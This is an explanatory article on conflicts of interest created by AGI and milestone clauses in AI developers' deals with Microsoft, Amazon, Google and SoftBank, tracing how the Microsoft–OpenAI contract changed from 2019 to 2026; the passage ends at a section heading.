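# Conflicts of interest in AI developers whose commercial partners hold rights tied to technical milestones

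## What is a right tied to a technical milestone, and why does it create a conflict of interest?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have together raised tens of billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, all of which also do business with them. A commercial partner is an investor that also licenses, hosts, sells or supplies something to the developer.

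In some of these deals, a right or payment depends on how capable the developer's models become. A partner might lose its licence once the developer builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Or it might owe the developer billions more once a target is met. The developer knows its own models better than almost anyone else, so its judgement of them helps determine who gets what. This creates a conflict of interest because people who have never seen the contract rely on the same judgement.

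### Why developers take money from their suppliers

When OpenAI announced its first deal with Microsoft in July 2019, it said its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. The obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, but OpenAI said that would have changed its focus, so it chose to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Costs have since grown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

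Cloud companies own the data centres where this training happens. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The developers received money and computing power, some of it at discounts much larger than certain advertised ones. The cloud companies received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and access to the developers' technology. The developers also promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Press reports put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $3 billion or more, at a time when Google had invested about $2.55 billion.

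This circular spending makes the investment less risky than it looks. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the company could resell the data-centre capacity or use it itself. Lee (2026) adds in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that much of Microsoft's $13 billion for OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI spent the credits on training, and Microsoft booked the usage as revenue.

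All three cloud companies also sell their customers access to a range of AI models and develop competing models of their own. FTC staff found that one of them saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Google's dealings with Anthropic are probably the fullest example. Google invests in Anthropic, while its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. Quartz (2026) reported that Google's cloud business will deliver five gigawatts of computing power to Anthropic over five years. According to Business Standard's *Google helps secure $35 billion funding for Anthropic data centres*, Google also agreed to backstop Anthropic's lease payments at five data centres, which will run on chips that Google supplies.

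Ties like these are much more common in AI than elsewhere. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, studied 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* reports that 55.2% of the money these companies received came from other AI companies. Deals in which an investor also traded with the company it funded made up 16.1% of transactions within the industry but 46.4% of their value. The 46.4% probably overstates how much the trading partners themselves invested, since the economists counted the whole funding round whenever one investor in it had a trading relationship with the company. In a broad sample of US firms, by comparison, only 3.3% of customer–supplier relationships came with a shareholding.

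A supplier can have a good economic reason to fund its customer. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* explains that a supplier can see how quickly the customer uses up what it buys, and so has a fair idea of whether the customer can pay. A bank would have to spend money to find that out. The arrangement is therefore not improper in itself, but particular terms can cause problems.

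### The parts of the contract

Most of these deals combine a few standard parts.

- A licence is permission to use technology that someone else owns. Microsoft has one for OpenAI's models and products, and it runs through 2032.
- An exclusive licence is one that the owner may not also give to others. Microsoft's licence was exclusive until April 2026, as the companies' own statements show; the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, put them in order.
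- A revenue share is a fixed percentage of one company's sales that it pays to another. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to Nusca (2026), in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*.
- A funding instalment is one part of a promised investment. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, and Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) reports that it set the first instalment at $15 billion and attached conditions to the rest.
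- A milestone is an event, named in the contract, on which a right or a payment depends. Google will put another $30 billion into Anthropic, on top of an initial $10 billion, if Anthropic hits performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Milestones can be technical, such as a test score, or commercial, such as a level of sales. The two can be hard to tell apart. "Performance targets" could mean either, and Microsoft and OpenAI at one point reportedly defined AGI, which sounds like a technical milestone, by the profits OpenAI's systems could generate.

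The developer's incentives depend more on what happens when the milestone is reached. An ending trigger is a milestone that ends or reduces a partner's rights. The best-known example is the AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts, under which reaching AGI ended or changed Microsoft's rights. A funding trigger is a milestone that obliges or allows a partner to invest more money, as with Google's $30 billion.

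Companies agree to ending triggers because they let a developer sell what it has today and keep what it hopes to build later. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Companies agree to funding triggers because they let an investor avoid paying in full for progress that may never come. The sums at stake can be very large. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". An event that could end such broad rights matters greatly to both companies.

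### Three things the drafters must settle

The more loosely a milestone is defined, the more the outcome depends on somebody's judgement. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If a contract uses this description, someone has to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether a system must actually do the work or only be able to. Willison also argues that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete.

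A contract can let the developer, its partner or an outsider declare that the milestone has been reached. The developer is the natural choice because it has the models and the test results, and under the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI. The choice matters because a contract can make rights depend on the declaration, or on somebody's confirmation of it, rather than directly on the milestone itself. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until a panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. If OpenAI had built AGI in 2027 and said nothing, those research rights would have continued.

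Under the October 2025 terms, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached the milestone. This kind of check guards against a developer claiming a milestone it hasn't reached, but not against one staying quiet about a milestone it has reached, unless the partner can also demand a ruling. Normally, only the companies that signed the contract can contest a declaration. A customer or government that thinks the declaration is wrong has no standing under the contract, even if it relied on the declaration.

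### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever a person's professional duty puts first, such as a patient's health or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, usually money, and wanting it is not normally wrong. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgements about the primary one.

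On this account, a conflict of interest is a risk and can exist without any wrongdoing. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, says that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anybody. The Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, guidance from the US government body that oversees research misconduct, likewise says that the conflict "lies in the situation". A doctor who owns shares in the maker of a drug has a conflict of interest when she prescribes it, even if every prescription is right. An institution can also have a conflict of interest.

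The National Academies chapter gives two reasons not to wait for bad behavior before objecting to a conflict of interest. First, outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and an institution's motives are even harder to establish. A serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Second, judging the decision on its merits doesn't help much. Most of the people it affects lack the knowledge to do so, those who have the knowledge may not get the chance until after the harm has occurred, and many decisions are close calls with decent arguments on each side. The chapter also cites research suggesting that people can be influenced without noticing it.

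This carries over fairly well to an AI developer. Whether a model amounts to AGI depends heavily on judgment, and the company holds much of the evidence. A research team that wants the next instalment can, without falsifying anything, choose the more flattering of two reasonable tests and sincerely believe it is the better one.

The case against milestone rights depends on showing that a developer owes someone an accurate account of its models, because a conflict of interest requires a primary duty that money could interfere with. Doctors have such a duty, since they owe their patients disinterested judgement. A critic could object that AI developers are more like car makers, which nobody expects to be impartial about their own cars.

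### Who is owed an accurate account

OpenAI has said that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That commits it to something like a duty to the public, even if a self-imposed one, and it can hardly fulfill that duty while misleading people about how close AGI is. It is harder to argue that a developer that has made no such promise has the same duty, but if these systems are as consequential as their makers think, people have a strong claim to know what the systems can do.

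Developers have less room to argue with regulators. The FTC asked about the three partnerships under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require a company to answer specific questions in writing. An official deciding whether a model needs tighter control has to start, in most cases, from what the developer reports about it.

Customers such as DoorDash, the food delivery company, build products on AI models. DoorDash runs a voice assistant on models it accesses through Amazon's cloud. A business like this can test a model on its own tasks, but it has little choice but to trust the developer's description of much else, such as how the model fails under attack or what it can do that nobody has tried yet.

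Other investors hold shares in the developer without the partner's special rights, and they act on what the company reports. Liu and Mishra, in *Who's paying whom?*, note that OpenAI's shares fell after the Financial Times reported annualised revenue $20 billion below what the company had suggested. The disputed figure was about sales, so the drop is only indirect evidence of how investors respond to claims about capability, but a claim that a model has reached AGI would presumably move the price at least as much.

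The commercial partner is better protected than any of these groups. FTC staff found that partners could see the developers' confidential performance and financial data, and that at least one partnership provided for the two companies to exchange employees. The partner therefore has some chance of noticing if a developer gives a slanted account of a model, while people outside the contract mostly do not.

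### An invented example

Suppose that a cloud company, Brightwater, signs these terms with a developer, Calder.

1. Brightwater invests $4 billion now, and Calder spends $3 billion of it on Brightwater's cloud.
2. Brightwater gets an exclusive licence to resell Calder's models, and Calder pays it 15% of its sales.
3. Brightwater invests another $6 billion when a Calder model completes, without help, 80% of an agreed set of week-long engineering tasks.
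4. The licence and the 15% payments end when Calder has built a model that does most office jobs as well as a trained employee.
5. Calder's board declares each milestone in writing. Brightwater then has 60 days to object, and if it does, three outside experts decide.

The third term is a funding trigger, and both companies could measure its milestone in much the same way. The fourth is an ending trigger, and its milestone is vague enough that they could argue over it for years. The fifth sets out who declares that a milestone has been met and who can contest the declaration, but Brightwater has no remedy if Calder never declares anything, and Calder's customers have no say. If Calder's engineers are writing the public report on their newest model in the same month that the board is considering a declaration, Calder has a conflict of interest, even if every figure in the report is right.

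## What did the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts say about AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first agreement in July 2019 and rewrote it in 2021, 2023, October 2025 and April 2026. They changed what counted as AGI, who could confirm it and what Microsoft would lose when AGI was achieved.

Outsiders can read only parts of these contracts. The 2019 agreement became public as evidence in a lawsuit, and a court order in the same case outlines the money and rights that Microsoft received in 2021 and 2023. The companies summarized the 2025 and 2026 versions in blog posts. Two of the best-known terms, a profit test of about $100 billion and a $38 billion cap on what OpenAI pays Microsoft, have been reported only in the press.

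### 2019: a licence that stops at AGI

The lawsuit was Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it about $38 million, sued in August 2024, claiming that its leaders had breached a charitable trust by turning it into a business and that Microsoft had helped them. The claim failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed. Ruwitch (2026) reported that it could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

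According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 2019 agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter uses almost the same wording, but with "systems" in the plural. The singular may be stricter. A developer with one model that writes software, another that does accounts and a third that handles customer calls could argue that its systems together satisfy the Charter, whereas the contract seems to require a single system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It is unclear whether the drafters intended the difference.

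The trial did not clarify the definition of AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", as The Information reported, and barred both sides from detailing the risks of AGI. The jury then decided the case on its timing, so there was no ruling on what the contract's words meant. Musk had asked for permission to appeal by 22 May, according to Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), and antitrust claims and counterclaims between his companies and OpenAI were still open.

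OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit parent, which had six members when VentureBeat wrote about the arrangement, the power to decide whether a system was AGI. OpenAI wrote that once the board decided a system was AGI, the system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". By that account, Microsoft had no say in the decision. The board was hardly neutral, though, because it controlled the organisation that would keep the technology.

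Under this wording, Microsoft would probably have kept its rights to OpenAI's older models after a declaration of AGI. OpenAI's explanation removes only the AGI system from the licence, which covered "pre-AGI technology". Models that OpenAI had already built would still fit that description, so Microsoft could have gone on selling them. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as one that would make Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". The commercial difference between the two readings is smaller than it looks, because few customers would pay much for old models if OpenAI were selling something better than a human worker.

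Microsoft did not have much to lose in 2019. According to the court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), it received three things for its first $1 billion: a right to profits of up to $20 billion, the position of sole cloud supplier to OpenAI, and an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. Microsoft also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models.

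Excluding AGI from the licence helped OpenAI reconcile its need for money with its founding commitment. Its founders had agreed that the foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. By 2017 they had come to think that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. In March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited what investors could earn, and promised to put its mission ahead of their returns. Licensing only the "pre-AGI technologies" of the OpenAI announcement let it take Microsoft's $1 billion while maintaining that it was not selling rights to AGI.

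Microsoft's reasons are harder to document. According to GeekWire, Satya Nadella testified at the trial that Microsoft had taken an enormous risk on a lab nobody else was willing to fund. A company in that position would presumably worry more about whether OpenAI produced anything useful than about losing a technology nobody yet knew how to build.

In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released that year. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion in return for up to $12 billion in profits, promised more supercomputing capacity, and received broader rights to commercialise the results. Each deal increased what Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI's board had declared AGI.

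### 2023: a test measured in profit

By April 2022 Microsoft was preparing to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI, and Nadella worried about how much Microsoft had come to depend on it. He wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", and he wanted to be sure it had access to the results. Under the published explanation of the AGI clause, OpenAI's board could have denied Microsoft access to the systems it would want most.

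The companies signed the new agreement in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The court order confirms the $10 billion, a promise of more computing capacity, and wider intellectual property rights for Microsoft. The order's outline of the deal includes no new test for AGI.

The profit test for AGI comes from a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The documents put these profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially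 valuable work and also be able to earn that much.

The court record helps explain the reported $100 billion figure. Microsoft's returns were capped on each of its three main investments, and the caps add up to close to that amount.

| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising from 2025 |
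| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion |

Microsoft president Brad Smith gave the company's board the same $92 billion total in a memo that month, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's ceiling therefore probably accounts for most of the $100 billion, and the ceilings of smaller early investors for the rest.

The $60 billion ceiling was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, reaching about $124 billion after four increases. The reports don't make clear whether the AGI test would have risen with it. If so, OpenAI could have moved further from AGI, as the contract defined it, each January without any change in its models.

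A test of this kind is difficult to apply even with a fixed sum. Profit that has been earned is easier to measure than general intelligence, but potential profit is about as open to argument. OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits, so somebody would have had to forecast the earnings of a product that might not even be on sale. Those earnings depend on much more than what the system can do. If three rivals had equally good systems, competition could push prices so low that none of them made $100 billion, even if each system could do most jobs better than people. The reported wording also has no time limit, so a fairly ordinary product might reach the sum by selling steadily for decades.

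Still, the test suited Microsoft much better than the definition it had accepted in 2019. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder, so a declaration of AGI was probably years away however good its models became. Microsoft also could not lose its rights until OpenAI had something capable of paying the early investors everything they could claim. According to press reports, which called the test "sufficient AGI", OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval before it could treat the test as passed.

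In return, OpenAI mainly got $10 billion and the computing power that came with it, just after ChatGPT had made it famous. It could also keep telling the public, correctly, that its agreement with Microsoft had a limit at AGI. Outsiders who knew only the Charter's definition of AGI would have had a quite different idea of where that limit was.

It is also uncertain how far the limit reached in this period. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Taken literally, that includes AGI, so the clause would take away much less from Microsoft before that date. Neither term is public, so it is hard to say how the two fitted together.

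### October 2025: an expert panel

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's right to a limited share of profits was part of the old structure, so the two companies had to agree on a replacement. They signed a nonbinding memorandum in September and announced the full agreement on 28 October, in almost identical posts by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025). The same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the restructuring in court, after securing concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

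The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. It also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, GeekWire reported. If AGI meant the ability to earn the maximum that early investors could receive, removing those caps seems to have left the 2023 test without the number it depended on. The companies may have fixed the old sum in the new contract or written a new definition, but neither appears in their posts.

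The posts do describe the new procedure, in which the expert panel checks any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies did not name the panel's members, state its criteria or define AGI, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out at the time. In a joint podcast, Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made clear that they had no shared definition or timeline.

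The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI. If the press reports about 2023 were right, it also benefited OpenAI, because the decision would no longer need approval from Microsoft, which had the most to lose from it. This doesn't settle whether such panels can do their job.

The October terms also split the consequences of AGI into several parts, which ended at different moments:

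- Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence". So did the arrangement under which Azure was the only cloud to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.
- OpenAI's revenue share payments lasted until the panel verified AGI. The posts give no other end date.
- Microsoft's research rights also ended on verification, or at the end of 2030 if that came first.
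- Limits on computing power applied to any AGI that Microsoft tried to build with OpenAI's technology, until somebody declared AGI. The companies set these limits well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

The posts refer to AGI, declared AGI and verified AGI, which most people would think of as one event, but the differences could have mattered. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2027 and the panel had rejected the declaration, then on the posts' wording Microsoft would have kept its revenue share and research rights, and the limits on its own AGI work would have ended. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have kept its exclusive licence, because "until AGI" could mean until the declaration, the verification or AGI itself. The contract may well have been more precise than the posts.

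The biggest change was to Microsoft's rights to models and products, which would run through 2032 and now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the posts do not define. AGI had been the only thing OpenAI would not license to Microsoft in 2019, but the 2025 terms gave Microsoft a licence to it, provided that OpenAI turned it into a product within the term.

The companies classed models intended only for internal use or research as part of OpenAI's research property, so Microsoft's access to an AGI that OpenAI kept to itself would have ended with Microsoft's research rights. Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of other models, and to the code for running and adapting them. The clause therefore protected OpenAI's methods and whatever OpenAI chose not to release, but it no longer denied Microsoft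 access to AGI as such.

Microsoft had good reasons to want these terms. Its products depended on OpenAI's models, and a licence with a fixed end date is much easier to plan around than one that OpenAI's board might cut short. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The companies listed this freedom among the changes, which implies that the earlier contracts restricted it. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

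In exchange, OpenAI gained more freedom to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match any other company's offer before OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere. OpenAI could develop some products jointly with third parties, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. The revenue share stayed, but OpenAI would pay it over a longer period, which helped because the company was still losing money.

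### February 2026: no change to an unpublished definition

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Azure. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft both published a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) to reassure people that the October terms still held. In it, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it were unchanged. The companies still did not publish the definition.

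Most of the statement is about which cloud provider could sell which services. Azure remained the only provider of "stateless" APIs (those that keep no memory of earlier requests) to OpenAI's models, even for requests that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. This implies that Amazon could offer services that did keep such a memory. The companies also said their revenue share had always included money from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so OpenAI could not reduce what it owed Microsoft by selling through Amazon.

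Microsoft had the stronger interest in putting this on record because Amazon was about to compete for the same customers. OpenAI could use the statement to show its new investors that its largest existing partner accepted the deals. But the passage on AGI had become more important because, under the October terms, Azure's exclusivity lasted until AGI. A definition that Amazon's customers could not read therefore helped determine when Amazon could sell the same services as Microsoft.

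### April 2026: payments without a milestone

The arrangement with Amazon changed after two months. According to reporting by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the next renegotiation was OpenAI's plan to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared could breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the result on 27 April, again in matching posts.

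| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a cap |
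| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI models on Azure | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | No change announced |

The dates in the table come from the companies' posts, and the percentages come from the press. The posts specify only that OpenAI will pay "the same percentage". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives that as 20%, and The Decoder, again relying on The Information, gives 20% for the payments Microsoft used to make to OpenAI. According to an update to GeekWire's trial coverage, The Information reported in May that the cap was $38 billion. If the 20% rate and the $38 billion cap are both right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion in sales that count towards the share.

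OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying a fifth of its revenue as soon as the panel verified AGI, perhaps in 2027. Without a verification, however, the October posts gave no date at which the payments would stop. The new terms remove both Microsoft's risk of losing the money early and OpenAI's risk of paying forever. The cap is worth more to OpenAI the faster its sales grow, because it would owe nothing on revenue beyond $190 billion.

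Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence in exchange for this certainty, so customers who want OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud no longer have to come to Azure for them. That loss matters less than it would have in 2023, when Microsoft's returns were capped and it depended more on selling the models itself. As a large shareholder, Microsoft now benefits when OpenAI sells through a competitor, and it also takes a share of that revenue. It has also stopped paying OpenAI a fifth of what it earns from selling the models on Azure.

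Neither of the April posts mentions AGI or the expert panel. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. Both are almost certainly right about the most commercially important terms, because the payments and the licence to models and products now run to fixed dates. The panel, which the companies had announced six months earlier, therefore had nothing left to decide about the payments or the licence.

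The exception may be the research rights, which the April posts don't mention. If the October term survived the amendment, a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models before 2030, but only once it was verified.

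## Which other AI investments depend on milestones?

OpenAI signed a deal in February 2026 under which it could receive $35 billion from Amazon if it meets an unpublished milestone. Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying their payments to AGI. Other investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have also set conditions on their funding. Most of the conditions that outsiders can identify concern revenue, computing capacity or the developer's legal structure, and hardly any concern what a model can do.

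### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

Under the deal of 27 February, $15 billion of Amazon's promised $50 billion was due by the end of March. The terms for the other $35 billion are in Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter between the two companies. Amazon filed it, with parts blacked out, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The money could reach OpenAI in three ways:

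- Until OpenAI listed on the stock market, Amazon could choose to buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after OpenAI notified it.
- If OpenAI gave notice that it planned to list, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its prospectus, whichever was later.

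The letter fixed the price at about $688 a share. The first route therefore worked like an option for Amazon, which could wait to see whether OpenAI's shares rose and then buy at that price. The other two routes protected OpenAI, because Amazon would have had to pay the fixed price even if the shares had fallen. The Mandatory Funding Event would have been most valuable to OpenAI when other investors were losing confidence.

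OpenAI was the first to judge whether the event had happened, and it had to notify Amazon within two business days. If the notice was late, Amazon could delay its payment correspondingly. The published text has no equivalent of the expert panel in the Microsoft contract, so if Amazon had disagreed, the dispute would have gone to a judge in Delaware. Amazon redacted the entire definition, which might include a test or a referee, on the ground that the omitted terms were private and "not material", an odd description given that $35 billion could depend on them.

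Amazon also concealed conditions that could have stopped the payment. The public text doesn't define the "Specified Event" that would have suspended Amazon's duty to buy, and it leaves two further conditions about commercial agreements blank. The commitment would have lapsed at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' agreement to develop services together had ended. GeekWire pointed out that this agreement is not public either.

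### Was the hidden milestone AGI?

Shortly before the deal, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The report is the best evidence that the event was AGI, but the companies were still negotiating and could have changed the terms before signing. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard.

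On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. The remark doesn't quite establish that, because it only rules out new deals that end at AGI. It is consistent with a deal that required Amazon to pay when OpenAI reached AGI.

The other descriptions don't make clear whether the milestone is AGI. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the letter, refers to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", in the plural. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, describes the alternative to a listing as the launch of an innovative product, which could be a loose paraphrase of AGI or a different milestone. The AGI reading is plausible and supported by one well-sourced report, but nobody has confirmed it.

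If the reading is right, between February and April 2026 OpenAI had an unusually strong financial interest in declaring that it had achieved AGI. A declaration could have brought in $35 billion from Amazon within about a week and, once verified, ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

### Amazon paid without waiting

Amazon invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it paid. LiFO reported that OpenAI had met neither condition and that the investment gave Amazon a stake of about 5%.

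In 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but this can't have forced Amazon to pay. Under the letter, a confidential filing allowed OpenAI to send Amazon its notice, but payment was due only after a public filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026.

The size of the payments also suggests that Amazon was using its right to buy shares when it chose. Both triggers obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, but the $13.7 billion paid for only some of them. This is not conclusive, because the letter allowed a partial purchase under a trigger if the law let Amazon buy only some of the shares at first, perhaps while it waited for a regulator's approval. The inference does agree with the Financial Times account.

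Amazon had commercial reasons not to wait. In February, it announced that OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on its cloud over eight years and to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. More cash made OpenAI a safer customer. Amazon had also seen how much an early stake in a developer could gain. It had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2025, and Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter values the resulting shares and notes at about $74 billion.

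The commitment and the Mandatory Funding Event both ended once Amazon had bought all the shares. The hidden milestone could have given OpenAI a reason to overstate its progress from the end of February to the end of July. The $35 billion was a weaker incentive to do so if OpenAI expected Amazon to pay early anyway.

### SoftBank and a condition about corporate form

In 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made funding for OpenAI conditional on OpenAI restructuring its for-profit arm. That September, Weber and Renbarger (2025) wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in its March funding round and $500 billion in more recent share sales, "but much is contingent on the conversion". They considered this a real threat to OpenAI that Anthropic didn't face.

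This milestone was neither technical nor commercial in the usual sense. Anyone could see whether it had happened, and OpenAI could not bring it closer by describing its models differently. Microsoft and California's attorney general could delay it. The condition probably strengthened Microsoft's position in the negotiations that produced the October 2025 terms, since OpenAI stood to lose funding if the talks failed. SoftBank's funding condition may therefore have affected the AGI clause, although it did not refer to AGI.

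SoftBank promised a further $30 billion in the February 2026 round. The Standard reported SoftBank's plan to pay in three instalments over the year and mentioned no milestone for them.

### Google's revenue targets for Anthropic

Anthropic's terms became much clearer on 26 October 2026, when it filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 documents attached to the filing, which include five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Google and the chip company Broadcom.

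When Google conditionally promised Anthropic $30 billion in April, neither company explained the "performance milestones", according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. The attached agreements show that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo. For six months, outsiders could not tell whether the money depended on sales or a test score. They still can't see the targets, because Anthropic redacted them.

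Revenue is easier to check than AGI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025. Companies prepare such figures under accounting rules, and auditors examine the annual ones. The contract still has to specify which sales count. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months. If Google's targets include these sales, Anthropic has a financial reason to be slow in cutting those customers off. The conflict of interest would then concern how Anthropic enforces its terms rather than any claim about capability.

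Google can also buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Any purchase would reduce the amount available under a separate financing facility. If that is the facility with the revenue targets, Anthropic could receive up to a third of the $30 billion without having to meet a target.

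### Capacity that Amazon has to deliver

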